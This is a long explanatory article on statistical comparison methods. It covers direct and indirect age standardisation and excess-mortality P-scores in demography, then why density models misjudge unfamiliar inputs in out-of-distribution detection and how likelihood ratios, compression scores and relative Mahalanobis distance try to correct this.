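The direct method also needs more data, because it requires the number of deaths in each age group, and it can give a lot of weight to a group with few people. One more death among the 1,000 old residents of Town A would raise the directly standardised rate from 6.5 to 7.0, or by 8 per cent, with the half-and-half population, but would raise the SMR by only 3 per cent. *Time to update the Japanese standard population for comparing mortality rates* describes the indirect method as preferable for small populations, or when only the total number of deaths is available, and the direct method as suited to large populations with known rates by age. An early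 textbook by Woods and Russell recommended the direct method whenever rates by age were available, according to *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics*. Analysts still use both methods, and DHSC's *PHEindicatormethods*, a software package for English public health statistics, calculates both.

### Excess deaths and the P-score

Analysts estimated excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic using standard rates from each country's own recent past instead of from another population. Epidemiologists call the percentage excess, (O − E)/E, the P-score. It equals the SMR minus one, so Town A's is 95 per cent and Town B's 2 per cent.

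Even within one country, expected deaths (E) must account for changes in age structure. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) recommends taking the death rates at each age from the years just before the pandemic, applying them to the population's age structure at the start of the period, and then ageing the population forward year by year. An analyst can check the method by running it from the start of the reference years to see whether it reproduces the total deaths in those years. In the paper's UK example, changes in age structure between 2017 and 2020 added about 30,000 expected deaths a year.

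*Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) puts the country's excess at 2.0 per cent of expected deaths (confidence interval 0.5 to 3.3 per cent), compared with nearly 10 per cent in many similar countries. Methods that ignore age tend to overestimate New Zealand's excess, and the error can matter a lot when the true excess is this small.

Even with the right E for each country, P-scores aren't comparable between countries, because the P-score has the same weakness as the SMR. Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley (2024), in *Population age structure dependency of the excess mortality P-score*, show that it is an average of the percentage excess at each age, weighted by each age group's share of expected deaths. The weights therefore depend on the ages at which people normally die, and only indirectly on the ages of the living. Multiplying the P-score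 by the expected crude death rate gives excess deaths per person, which depend directly on the ages of the living. For Town A, 0.947 × 1.9 per 1,000 is 1.8 per 1,000, as in the table above.

If the percentage excess rises in a straight line with age, the P-score equals the percentage excess at the average age of expected deaths. Suppose the excess is zero at birth and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each year of age. A country where the average age of expected deaths is 82 then has a P-score of 16.4 per cent, and a country where it is 72 has a P-score of 14.4 per cent, only two points lower.

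### How much of the gap between countries comes from age structure?

Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley measured the effect for 25 European countries in 2021, 2022 and 2023. They took observed deaths from a database of weekly deaths and estimated the number at each single year of age. They calculated expected deaths with the Lee–Carter model, which projects past trends in death rates at each age. They fitted the model to data from 2000 to 2019 for most countries and multiplied the projected rates by United Nations population figures.

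They then compared every pair of countries, separately for women and men, with a method that Kitagawa published in 1955. It splits the difference between two P-scores into two parts:

- The mortality effect is the difference in percentage excess at each age, weighted by the average of the two countries' shares of expected deaths at that age.
- The structure effect is the difference in the shares of expected deaths at each age, weighted by the average of the two countries' percentage excesses.

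In both Town A and Town B, the percentage excess is 200 for the young and zero for the old, so the mortality effect is zero. Young people account for 47.4 per cent of expected deaths in Town A and 1.1 per cent in Town B. Multiplying this difference of 46.3 percentage points by the 200 per cent excess gives a structure effect of 92.5 points, which is the whole gap between the two P-scores.

The European results were very different. In most pairs of countries in 2021, the mortality effect made up 75 to 100 per cent of the two effects combined. The share was lower in a few pairs, especially those with Iceland. Where the structure effect was larger, the two P-scores were usually close or not significantly different. The results for 2022 and 2023 were similar. The percentages compare the sizes of the two effects without their signs, so they aren't always shares of the gap. If a mortality effect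 of +6 points and a structure effect of −3 points produce a gap of 3 points, the mortality effect counts as 67 per cent although it is twice the gap.

As a second test, Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley standardised the P-scores by giving every country the same age distribution of expected deaths, taken from all 25 countries combined. The table shows some of the results for women in 2021, ranked from the lowest P-score (1) to the highest (25).

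| Country | P-score (%) | Standardised P-score (%) | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | −2.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Iceland | 0.0 | 9.6 | 3 | 15 |
| Germany | 4.1 | 4.3 | 8 | 7 |
| Hungary | 17.0 | 14.4 | 17 | 17 |
| Slovakia | 37.2 | 34.6 | 24 | 24 |
| Bulgaria | 41.3 | 35.8 | 25 | 25 |

In 2021, the rank correlation between the plain and standardised P-scores, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.94 for women and 0.99 for men. It was at least 0.92 for both sexes in all three years. Almost all of the reordering among women in 2021 came from Iceland, which had too few deaths for reliable estimates. Its plain P-score had a confidence interval of −5.4 to 6.1 per cent. Standardising changed some gaps between countries more than it changed the ranking. The gap in P-scores between Bulgarian and Austrian women shrank from 43.7 to 35.5 points.

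Age structure has little effect on comparisons within Europe, where people in different countries normally die at similar ages. When Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley instead gave each age group the same share of expected deaths, the rank correlations fell to between 0.2 and 0.54. That distribution is unrealistic because it gives children as much weight as people in their eighties, but the result shows that the choice of weights can matter. They warn against assuming that age structure matters as little in worldwide comparisons, heat waves or influenza epidemics. They also say that the model used to calculate E affects European rankings much more than age structure.

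### Where age structure matters more

Groups compared within a country can differ more in age than European countries differ from one another. *Difference in excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic depending on marital status* reports these results for Japanese men aged 65 or older.

| | P-score (%) | Standardised P-score (%) | Excess deaths per 100,000 a year | Standardised excess per 100,000 a year |
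|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 7.0 | 7.0 | 227 | 265 |
| Never married | 14.0 | 22.3 | 468 | 1,104 |
| Widowed | 9.9 | 10.4 | 834 | 553 |
| Divorced | 11.1 | 14.6 | 592 | 1,061 |

Standardising raises the P-score of never-married men by more than half. The effect on excess deaths per person is larger and changes the ranking. Widowed men have the highest excess per person before standardisation, but afterwards the excess for never-married and divorced men is about twice theirs. This is probably because more widowed men are at older ages, where death rates are high, while never-married and divorced men are concentrated in the younger part of the group.

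Excess deaths per person can also mislead when the cities being compared have different age structures. *Modelling extensions for multi-location studies in environmental epidemiology* standardised the excess mortality rates of five Italian cities to the average Italian age structure. The rates rose in Caserta and Cagliari, which have young populations, and fell in La Spezia, which has an old one. They hardly changed in Varese and Forlì, where the age structure is close to the national average. For the same reason, *Covid-19 related excess mortality* applied each country's death rates by age to a common European age distribution before comparing excess deaths per person in 2020–2022.

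Worldwide comparisons often use plain P-scores. In *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development*, Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues (2026) used them to study 174 countries in 2020 and 2021. They chose the P-score because it accounts for population size and baseline mortality. They found that measures of social and economic development predicted P-scores better than reported COVID-19 cases did.

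Even after dividing by E, P-scores still depend on the ages at which people normally die. Suppose the pandemic raises mortality by 5 per cent below the age of 60 and by 20 per cent above it in every country. A country where half of expected deaths occur before 60 then has a P-score of 12.5 per cent, and one where a tenth do has a P-score of 18.5 per cent. People in poorer countries tend to die younger, so part of the link between development and P-scores could come from age structure alone. The direction of the bias depends on which ages have the larger percentage increase. If mortality rose by 20 per cent below 60 and 5 per cent above, the two P-scores would be 12.5 and 6.5 per cent.

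## Why do density models score unfamiliar inputs as familiar, and does a likelihood ratio repair it?

Epidemiologists can look up standard death rates, but no published table gives the expected score of a photograph or a stretch of DNA. Machine-learning researchers can train a density model instead. It assigns a probability to every possible input, and training adjusts it to make the training data as probable as possible. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training such a model on familiar data and flagging any input with a low likelihood as unfamiliar. The method needs no labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. It long seemed out of reach for images because no model described them well enough until networks such as PixelCNN++ and Glow appeared in the late 2010s.

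In 2018 two groups of researchers, led by Eric Nalisnick and Hyunsun Choi, reported that the method fails badly on standard image sets. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, than to CIFAR-10 images. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN. Its AUROC was 0.026, where guessing would give 0.5. When they trained the network on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.997.

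Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 correctly give images of random noise the lowest likelihood, so a reversed score would make noise the most familiar input.

### Blank pixels and GC-content

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren and colleagues looked for the features that raise the likelihood. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes on a black background, and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so an image's log-likelihood is the sum of 784 terms, one per pixel. A black pixel in a black area is easy to predict and lowers the sum very little. The share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood, and the digits scored as more familiar than the clothes.

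A similar problem occurs with bacterial DNA. GC-content is the percentage of a sequence's letters that are G or C, and it ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent across bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, but they also have their own characteristic patterns. The density model gave high likelihoods to sequences with a high GC-content, whether or not they contained the patterns of the training bacteria. An estimated 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified yet, so a program that sorts sequences into known classes will keep encountering unknown ones.

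### How the background cancels

As the first section explained, Ren and colleagues treat an input x as a background part, B, and a semantic part, S. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product, p(x) = p(B) × p(S). Let p be the model of the familiar data and q the background model. The log-likelihood ratio is then

ln p(x) − ln q(x) = [ln p(B) − ln q(B)] + [ln p(S) − ln q(S)].

The method assumes that both models describe the background equally well, so that the first bracket is about zero. It also assumes that the first model concentrates its probability more sharply on the semantic patterns of the training data, so that the second bracket is large for familiar inputs. The table shows invented log-likelihoods for a picture of a shirt and a picture of a digit.

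| | Shirt (familiar) | Digit (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| First model, background pixels | −200 | −100 |
| First model, other pixels | −900 | −700 |
| First model, total | −1,100 | −800 |
| Background model, background pixels | −200 | −100 |
| Background model, other pixels | −1,300 | −700 |
| Background model, total | −1,500 | −800 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 400 | 0 |

The digit has the higher likelihood, so it looks more familiar. The background pixels cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the shirt scores 400 higher than the digit. The real scores followed this pattern, with digits close to zero and clothes mostly positive.

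Ren and colleagues made training data for the background model by giving each pixel or DNA letter a fixed probability of being replaced with a different value chosen at random. Genetic mutations inspired the method. Replacing 10 to 20 per cent of positions worked well in most experiments. The background model had the same architecture as the first model, and some versions also penalised large weights to discourage it from memorising the data.

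The first assumption can't hold exactly with this recipe. A model trained on images with 10 per cent of their pixels changed at random will give a blank pixel a probability of at most about 0.9, even in a blank area. If the first model gives that pixel a probability close to 1, each blank pixel adds about 0.105 to the log ratio. An image with 600 blank pixels then gets 21 more from them than an image with 400, so the ratio still favours plain images. This bias is small compared with differences of several hundred, but it grows with the share of altered pixels.

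| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Ten classes of bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The likelihood ratio helped least on DNA, the most realistic of the three tests. Ren and colleagues trained on classes discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016, using 250-letter sequences. With the ratio, a threshold that classifies 80 per cent of one group correctly misclassifies 47 per cent of the other, compared with 66 per cent for the plain likelihood. The score became roughly independent of GC-content, but bacteria that were genetically close to the training classes remained harder to detect.

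Ren and colleagues also needed unfamiliar data to choose the share of altered positions and the weight penalty. They used images of letters for Fashion-MNIST, grey versions of the photographs for CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for DNA. These data were separate from the final test set, but a user of the method still needs some idea of what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Ren and colleagues also report that simulated unfamiliar data can be used for tuning.

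### Using a compressed file as the background score

A second trained model isn't the only possible background. Serrà and colleagues, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used the size of a compressed image file. Any lossless compressor implies a probability model, because a file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L. A 10-bit file, for example, corresponds to a probability of 1/1,024, the same as one particular sequence of ten fair coin flips. Their score is

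S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where a higher score means a less familiar image. Apart from the sign, this is a log-likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model.

Serrà and colleagues divide both terms by the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the trained model uses 0.5 bits per value for a nearly blank image and the compressor uses 0.1. The score is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, so the image looks unfamiliar. For a photograph like those in the training set, the model might use 3.4 bits and the compressor 4.4, giving a score of −1.0.

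They chose file size because likelihood seemed mostly to measure how simple an image is. In one experiment, they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. Across many image sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would therefore have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood did.

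With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.001 to 1.000 on MNIST, from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.609 to 0.931 on traffic signs. Gains were smaller when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, it rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. On TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, it fell from 0.642 to 0.589 with PixelCNN++.

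Some of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably comes from the network fitting its training images too closely. That score was measured against the photographs used in training, and Glow's corrected score also separated these from new CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.618.

The method needs no second network and has no settings to tune. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, object that the choice of complexity measure can be arbitrary and that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

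### Why a density depends on the units

Many density models, including Glow, give a probability density instead of a probability. A density is a probability per unit, such as per metre, so it changes if we describe the same object in a different way. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and side length s has density 2s, so larger cubes are more common. The background model gives every side length a density of 1. We can describe each cube by its side length or by its volume, s³.

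| | Cube with side 0.3 m | Cube with side 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|
| Factory density, per metre of side | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Background density, per metre of side | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Factory density, per cubic metre of volume | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| Background density, per cubic metre of volume | 3.70 | 0.41 |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 1.80 |

A detector that flags low densities would flag the small cube if the factory records sides and the large cube if it records volumes. Changing from side length s to volume divides both models' densities for a given cube by 3s², the rate at which volume grows with s, so their ratio stays the same.

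Changing the brightness scale can change how images rank by density. Le Lan and Dinh showed in 2021 that likelihood can therefore fail as a detector even if the model is perfect.

This can't be the whole explanation for the failure on house numbers, because PixelCNN++ also fails, and the probabilities it assigns to whole pixel values don't change if we relabel the values. But probabilities have a similar problem, because they depend on how finely we divide things into categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs, each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. A model that distinguishes breeds makes any dog look 100 times less familiar than any cat, and this difference doesn't help detect other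 species.

### Typicality, estimation error and complexity

Researchers disagree about why the paradox occurs. One explanation is that a distribution's most probable outcome can be very different from its typical outcomes. If we flip the 75 per cent coin 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a log-likelihood of −28.8. Each sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails has a log-likelihood of only −56.2, but there are so many of them that the coin almost always produces something similar. It lands heads 100 times in a row about three times in ten trillion attempts, yet a detector that flags low likelihoods would never flag that sequence, because no other sequence has a higher likelihood.

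An outcome is called typical if it resembles what a distribution ordinarily produces. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. Subtracting the average doesn't change how inputs are ranked, but ignoring the sign of the difference can. In Kim and Yoon's tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this method raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.026 to 0.887 but lowered it for photographs of celebrities' faces from 0.635 to 0.363.

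Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which feature we measure. Suppose each input consists of thousands of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An input made entirely of zeros has the highest possible density. Its distance from zero is very unusual, since ordinary inputs all lie at about the same large distance. But the average of its values is ordinary, because ordinary inputs also average about zero.

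Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the failures come from estimation error rather than typicality, meaning that the models assign the wrong probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. Training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to training data and doesn't directly test what it gives to other inputs. Models may also learn general features of images instead of the content of their training set. Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of textures and found that a diffusion model trained only on photographs of objects could often reconstruct the original pictures accurately.

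The third explanation is complexity, and a formula published by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem in 2022 shows how it relates to the other two. Let F be the true distribution of familiar inputs and U that of unfamiliar ones. The entropy H of a distribution is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for its outcomes, and D(F‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of F from the model p. The average log-likelihood of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar inputs is

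D(U‖p) − D(F‖p) + H(U) − H(F).

The difference should be positive, but it is negative when the familiar data have much higher entropy than the unfamiliar data. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 photographs is perfect except that it gives house numbers a total probability of one in a billion, spread among them in the right proportions. D(U‖p) is then about 30 bits and D(F‖p) is almost zero. If house numbers need one bit less per value than the photographs, H(U) − H(F) is −3,072 bits. The house numbers then score 3,042 bits higher on average, although the model would generate one only once in a billion samples. So if the difference in complexity is large, an estimation error too small to notice is enough to produce the paradox.

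Kim and Yoon tested the effect of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy, and leaving the familiar photographs unchanged. The AUROC rose steadily with the amount of noise and came close to 1 at a noise standard deviation of about 0.01. A real detector can't use this method because it requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar.

Their practical version therefore uses a second network, trained on other photographs, to measure how much each image resembles the training images, and adds more noise to the less similar ones. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.026 to 0.992, and was 0.994 when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise. Similarity alone gave an AUROC of 0.995, so the likelihood added nothing to detection here. The result with pure noise shows that the model's likelihood can depend strongly on entropy and very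 little on what an image shows.

Bomatter and colleagues detect unfamiliar images without using the likelihood. A flow model converts random noise into images by a reversible transformation, so they run it backwards to turn an image into a list of numbers. For a familiar image, these numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They test whether the numbers follow that distribution and whether they are correlated with one another. Both tests work on a single image and need no unfamiliar data. In comparisons between image sets, the method did better than plain likelihood and typicality.

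They also describe a flaw in some benchmarks. Researchers who compare image sets of different sizes must resize one of them, and enlarging small images makes them blurry. One earlier detector was apparently detecting this blur. Its AUROC between CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

### When the ratio does worse than plain likelihood

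Neither the trained background model nor the compressor helps in every case. As the first section explained, *Resultant* (2024) derives that subtracting a background score widens the average gap only if the background model gives unfamiliar inputs a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones. This tends to hold when the unfamiliar images are simpler, such as house numbers when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. If we swap the two sets, the condition tends to fail, and the correction subtracts more from the familiar images.

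Two sets of experiments test this. *Resultant* used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it, and Kim and Yoon used a flow model. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood, then that of the likelihood ratio.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Autoencoder | Flow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.235 → 0.961 | 0.880 → 0.972 |
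| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 → 0.298 | 0.026 → 0.851 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 → 0.678 | 0.582 → 0.183 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 → 0.979 | 0.997 → 0.964 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.979 → 0.087 |

The ratio helped on Fashion-MNIST with both networks. On CIFAR-10 it almost repaired the flow model but left the autoencoder worse than guessing, far below the 0.931 that Ren and colleagues reported with PixelCNN++. It took the flow model trained on MNIST from nearly perfect to almost always wrong. A user who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't tell in advance whether the correction will help.

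The compressor correction has the same weakness. It lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341 for the flow model trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST. Images of clothes compress to larger files than images of digits, so the correction makes the clothes look more familiar.

The correction can be useful even where the condition in *Resultant* fails, because the condition concerns only averages, while the AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. Suppose familiar inputs score 100 higher than unfamiliar ones on average, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The AUROC is then 0.76. A correction that reduces the gap to 50 but removes most of the shared variation, leaving a standard deviation of 20, raises the AUROC to 0.96.

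*Resultant* makes the complexity correction two-sided. An image gets the largest bonus when its complexity matches the training average, and a smaller one when it is simpler or more complex. This resembles the typicality test, applied to complexity instead of likelihood. The method also replaces the distribution that the autoencoder normally assumes for its codes with one fitted to the codes of the training data. The combined score matched or beat plain likelihood on all ten pairs of image sets in the main comparison. For example, it scored 0.945 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and 0.999 with the two sets swapped.

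### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make the more general criticism that a density model does not estimate what a user wants to know, which is how probable it is that an input came from a different source. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), the density of x among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. A density model estimates only p(x), which in general does not determine the ratio.

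They illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The correct model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it flags values far from 0 in either direction. But unfamiliar values are mostly high, so flagging very low values only adds false alarms. A model centred far below 0 describes the familiar data badly but is a better detector because it flags only high values. The table gives the AUROC for these two scores and for three likelihood ratios that use the correct model with different background models.

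| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, correct model (mean 0) | 0.855 |
| Likelihood, model centred far below zero | 0.921 |
| Ratio, background with mean 2 | 0.921 |
| Ratio, background with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 | 0.855 |
| Ratio, background with mean −2 | 0.079 |

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real models. They fitted a simple density model to an image classifier's features, then steadily worsened its fit to the familiar data. Detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step. As flow models trained on celebrity faces fitted the faces better, they first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 images and then got worse.

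This is strong evidence against using likelihood alone, but weaker evidence against the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate a ratio of two densities, but their experiments with density models score each input with a single model. In the likelihood ratio, a background model takes the place of p(x | unfamiliar). If it matches the true source of unfamiliar inputs, the ratio is the best possible score by the Neyman–Pearson result, and it reaches 0.921 in the example without distorting the model of the familiar data.

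The difficulty is that the source of unfamiliar inputs is usually unknown. In the example, a broad background centred on 0 gives no improvement, and one centred on the wrong side is far worse than guessing. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with a classifier trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for everything else. When they used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, the classifier correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A background model made from altered training data, or a general compressor, is also a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and the tests on MNIST show what happens if the guess is wrong.

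### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Most of these failures involve images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow model's plain likelihood on 47 tabular data sets. It had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC over the same data sets, so all the figures may be somewhat too high.

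The likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5 on only one of the 47 data sets, which describes yeast proteins. It scored 0.465 there, but eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5, so the data set seems hard for any detector. Kim and colleagues count a failure as paradoxical only if most other methods do much better, and they found no such cases. Their rule is strict, because one method that is only slightly better is enough to rule a case out. Even so, no method beat the likelihood by more than 0.166 on any of the data sets. By contrast, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, plain likelihood can score 0.064 while other detectors score above 0.9.

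Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In the formula above, a gap of one bit per dimension adds up to 3,072 bits for an image but less than 100 for such a table. To test this, they reduced images to fewer, statistically independent components and trained flow models on those. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still worse than guessing. Dimension therefore explains only part of the paradox.

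They also point to correlation. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so an image varies in far fewer independent ways than it has pixels. In 2021, Pope and colleagues estimated the number of independent ways, called the intrinsic dimension, for four image sets, and it was at most 2 per cent of the number of values in an image. Kim and colleagues estimated it for the tables, and in four of them it was between 39 and 81 per cent of the number of columns. Strong correlation between neighbouring pixels can lead a flow model to learn how pixels relate in images generally, instead of what distinguishes its training images.

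The same method also worked fairly well on images and texts that another network had converted into embeddings. It did better than six other neural-network detectors on nine of ten data sets. Its AUROC was 0.953 on embeddings of CIFAR-10 images but only 0.584 on those of house numbers.

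## Does a background correction help detectors built on trained networks?

Many detectors reuse a network trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, instead of modeling pixels or letters. They score the network's features, which are the numbers in the last layer before its output. Like the embeddings in search systems, features are similar for similar inputs.

In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose features lie far from those of every training class. The calculation has four steps:

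1. For each class k, average the features of its training inputs to get a class mean μₖ.
2. Measure how features vary around their class means, pooled over all classes, to get a shared covariance C.
3. For a new input with features z, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, Mₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ).
4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score. A large score means an unfamiliar input.

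The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the class mean in each direction, relative to the usual spread in that direction. It equals l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …, where l is the input's offset from the mean along one direction and λ is the variance in that direction. An offset of 6 where the variance is 4 adds 36/4 = 9, and a much smaller offset of 1 where the variance is 0.25 still adds 4.

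If the features follow a normal distribution, each direction adds 1 on average to the distance between a familiar input and its own class mean. The expected distance is therefore the number of directions, which is the same for every input, so subtracting it can't change the ranking.

### The relative distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a quantity that does vary between inputs. Jie Ren also led the 2019 work on background models for images and DNA. Here the background model is a single normal distribution fitted to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels. It has its own mean μ₀ and covariance C₀. If M₀(z) is the distance to it, the relative Mahalanobis distance to class k is

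Rₖ(z) = Mₖ(z) − M₀(z),

and the smallest Rₖ is the score. The method needs no second network, has no settings to tune and uses no unfamiliar data.

The relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio apart from a scale and a constant. The log-density of a normal distribution is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, minus half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, minus a term that depends only on the number of features. Subtracting one log-density from the other gives

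ln pₖ(z) − ln p₀(z) = −½ Rₖ(z) + ½ ln(det C₀ / det C).

All classes share C, so the last term is the same for every input and every class. Ranking by the smallest relative distance is therefore the same as ranking by the largest likelihood ratio between a class and the background.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, connect this score to mixture models that allow for unseen classes. This suggests that we can read the background distribution as describing where members of a new class would fall, if new classes are scattered like the known ones.

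### What the subtraction removes

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows why the plain distance can fail. Each input has 1,024 independent features with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first feature has an average of −1 or +1 in the two familiar classes and −3 or +3 in the unfamiliar ones. The other 1,023 have the same distribution for all inputs.

An unfamiliar input lies about 2/0.25 = 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The 1,023 other features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,023) = 45. Given that much noise in both groups, a gap of 64 implies an AUROC of about 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.831.

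The background distribution covers both classes, so the first feature's variance there is 1.06. That feature adds about 8.5 to the background distance of an unfamiliar input and about 1 to that of a familiar one, so subtracting the background distance narrows the gap from 64 to about 56. But the other 1,023 features have almost the same distribution in both models, so their contributions cancel, the noise of 45 nearly disappears, and the AUROC rises to 1.

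The same thing happened, less cleanly, in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar images had clearly larger distances than familiar ones in the 120 directions where the features varied most. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which made up a large part of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance removed almost all of their contribution.

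Dropping all but the top 76 directions worked nearly as well as the relative distance, with an AUROC of 0.797 compared with 0.811 in the same test. But Ren and colleagues chose 76 by trying every possible cut-off on the test itself, which a user without unfamiliar data couldn't do.

### Large gains before fine-tuning, small losses after

The table gives AUROCs for three kinds of network. Some were trained only on the familiar data. Pre-trained networks were trained on a large general collection and then left unchanged. Fine-tuned networks were pre-trained in the same way, then trained further to classify the familiar data. BERT is a language model design from Google, and CLINC150 is a set of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fit none of its 150 categories.

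| Network | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Trained from scratch | Ten classes of bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Pre-trained vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Pre-trained BERT | CLINC150 requests | Requests outside the categories | 0.755 | 0.920 |
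| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | CLINC150 requests | Requests outside the categories | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Ten classes of bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The correction helped every network that hadn't been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning improved the plain distance's results more than the correction did on images and requests, but not on DNA. Even on DNA, the relative distance scored below the 0.755 that the 2019 likelihood ratio between two density models reached on the same benchmark.

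On DNA, the plain distance also became a worse detector as training went on. Its AUROC on the network trained from scratch fell from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531 after 500,000, even though the network's classification accuracy improved. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. During BERT's fine-tuning, the plain distance's AUROC briefly reached 0.775, higher than the relative distance's final AUROC. But a user with no unfamiliar examples wouldn't know to stop training there, and the network classified only 84 per cent of test sequences correctly at that point, compared with 90 per cent at the end.

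### Why the correction can lower the score

The subtraction treats everything the classes have in common as noise. Suppose an unfamiliar input looks ordinary in every direction that separates the classes but lies 8 standard deviations out in a direction where all the classes have the same mean. The plain and background distances each rise by 64, because the two models have the same variance there. The relative distance doesn't change, so the corrected score misses a very unusual input.

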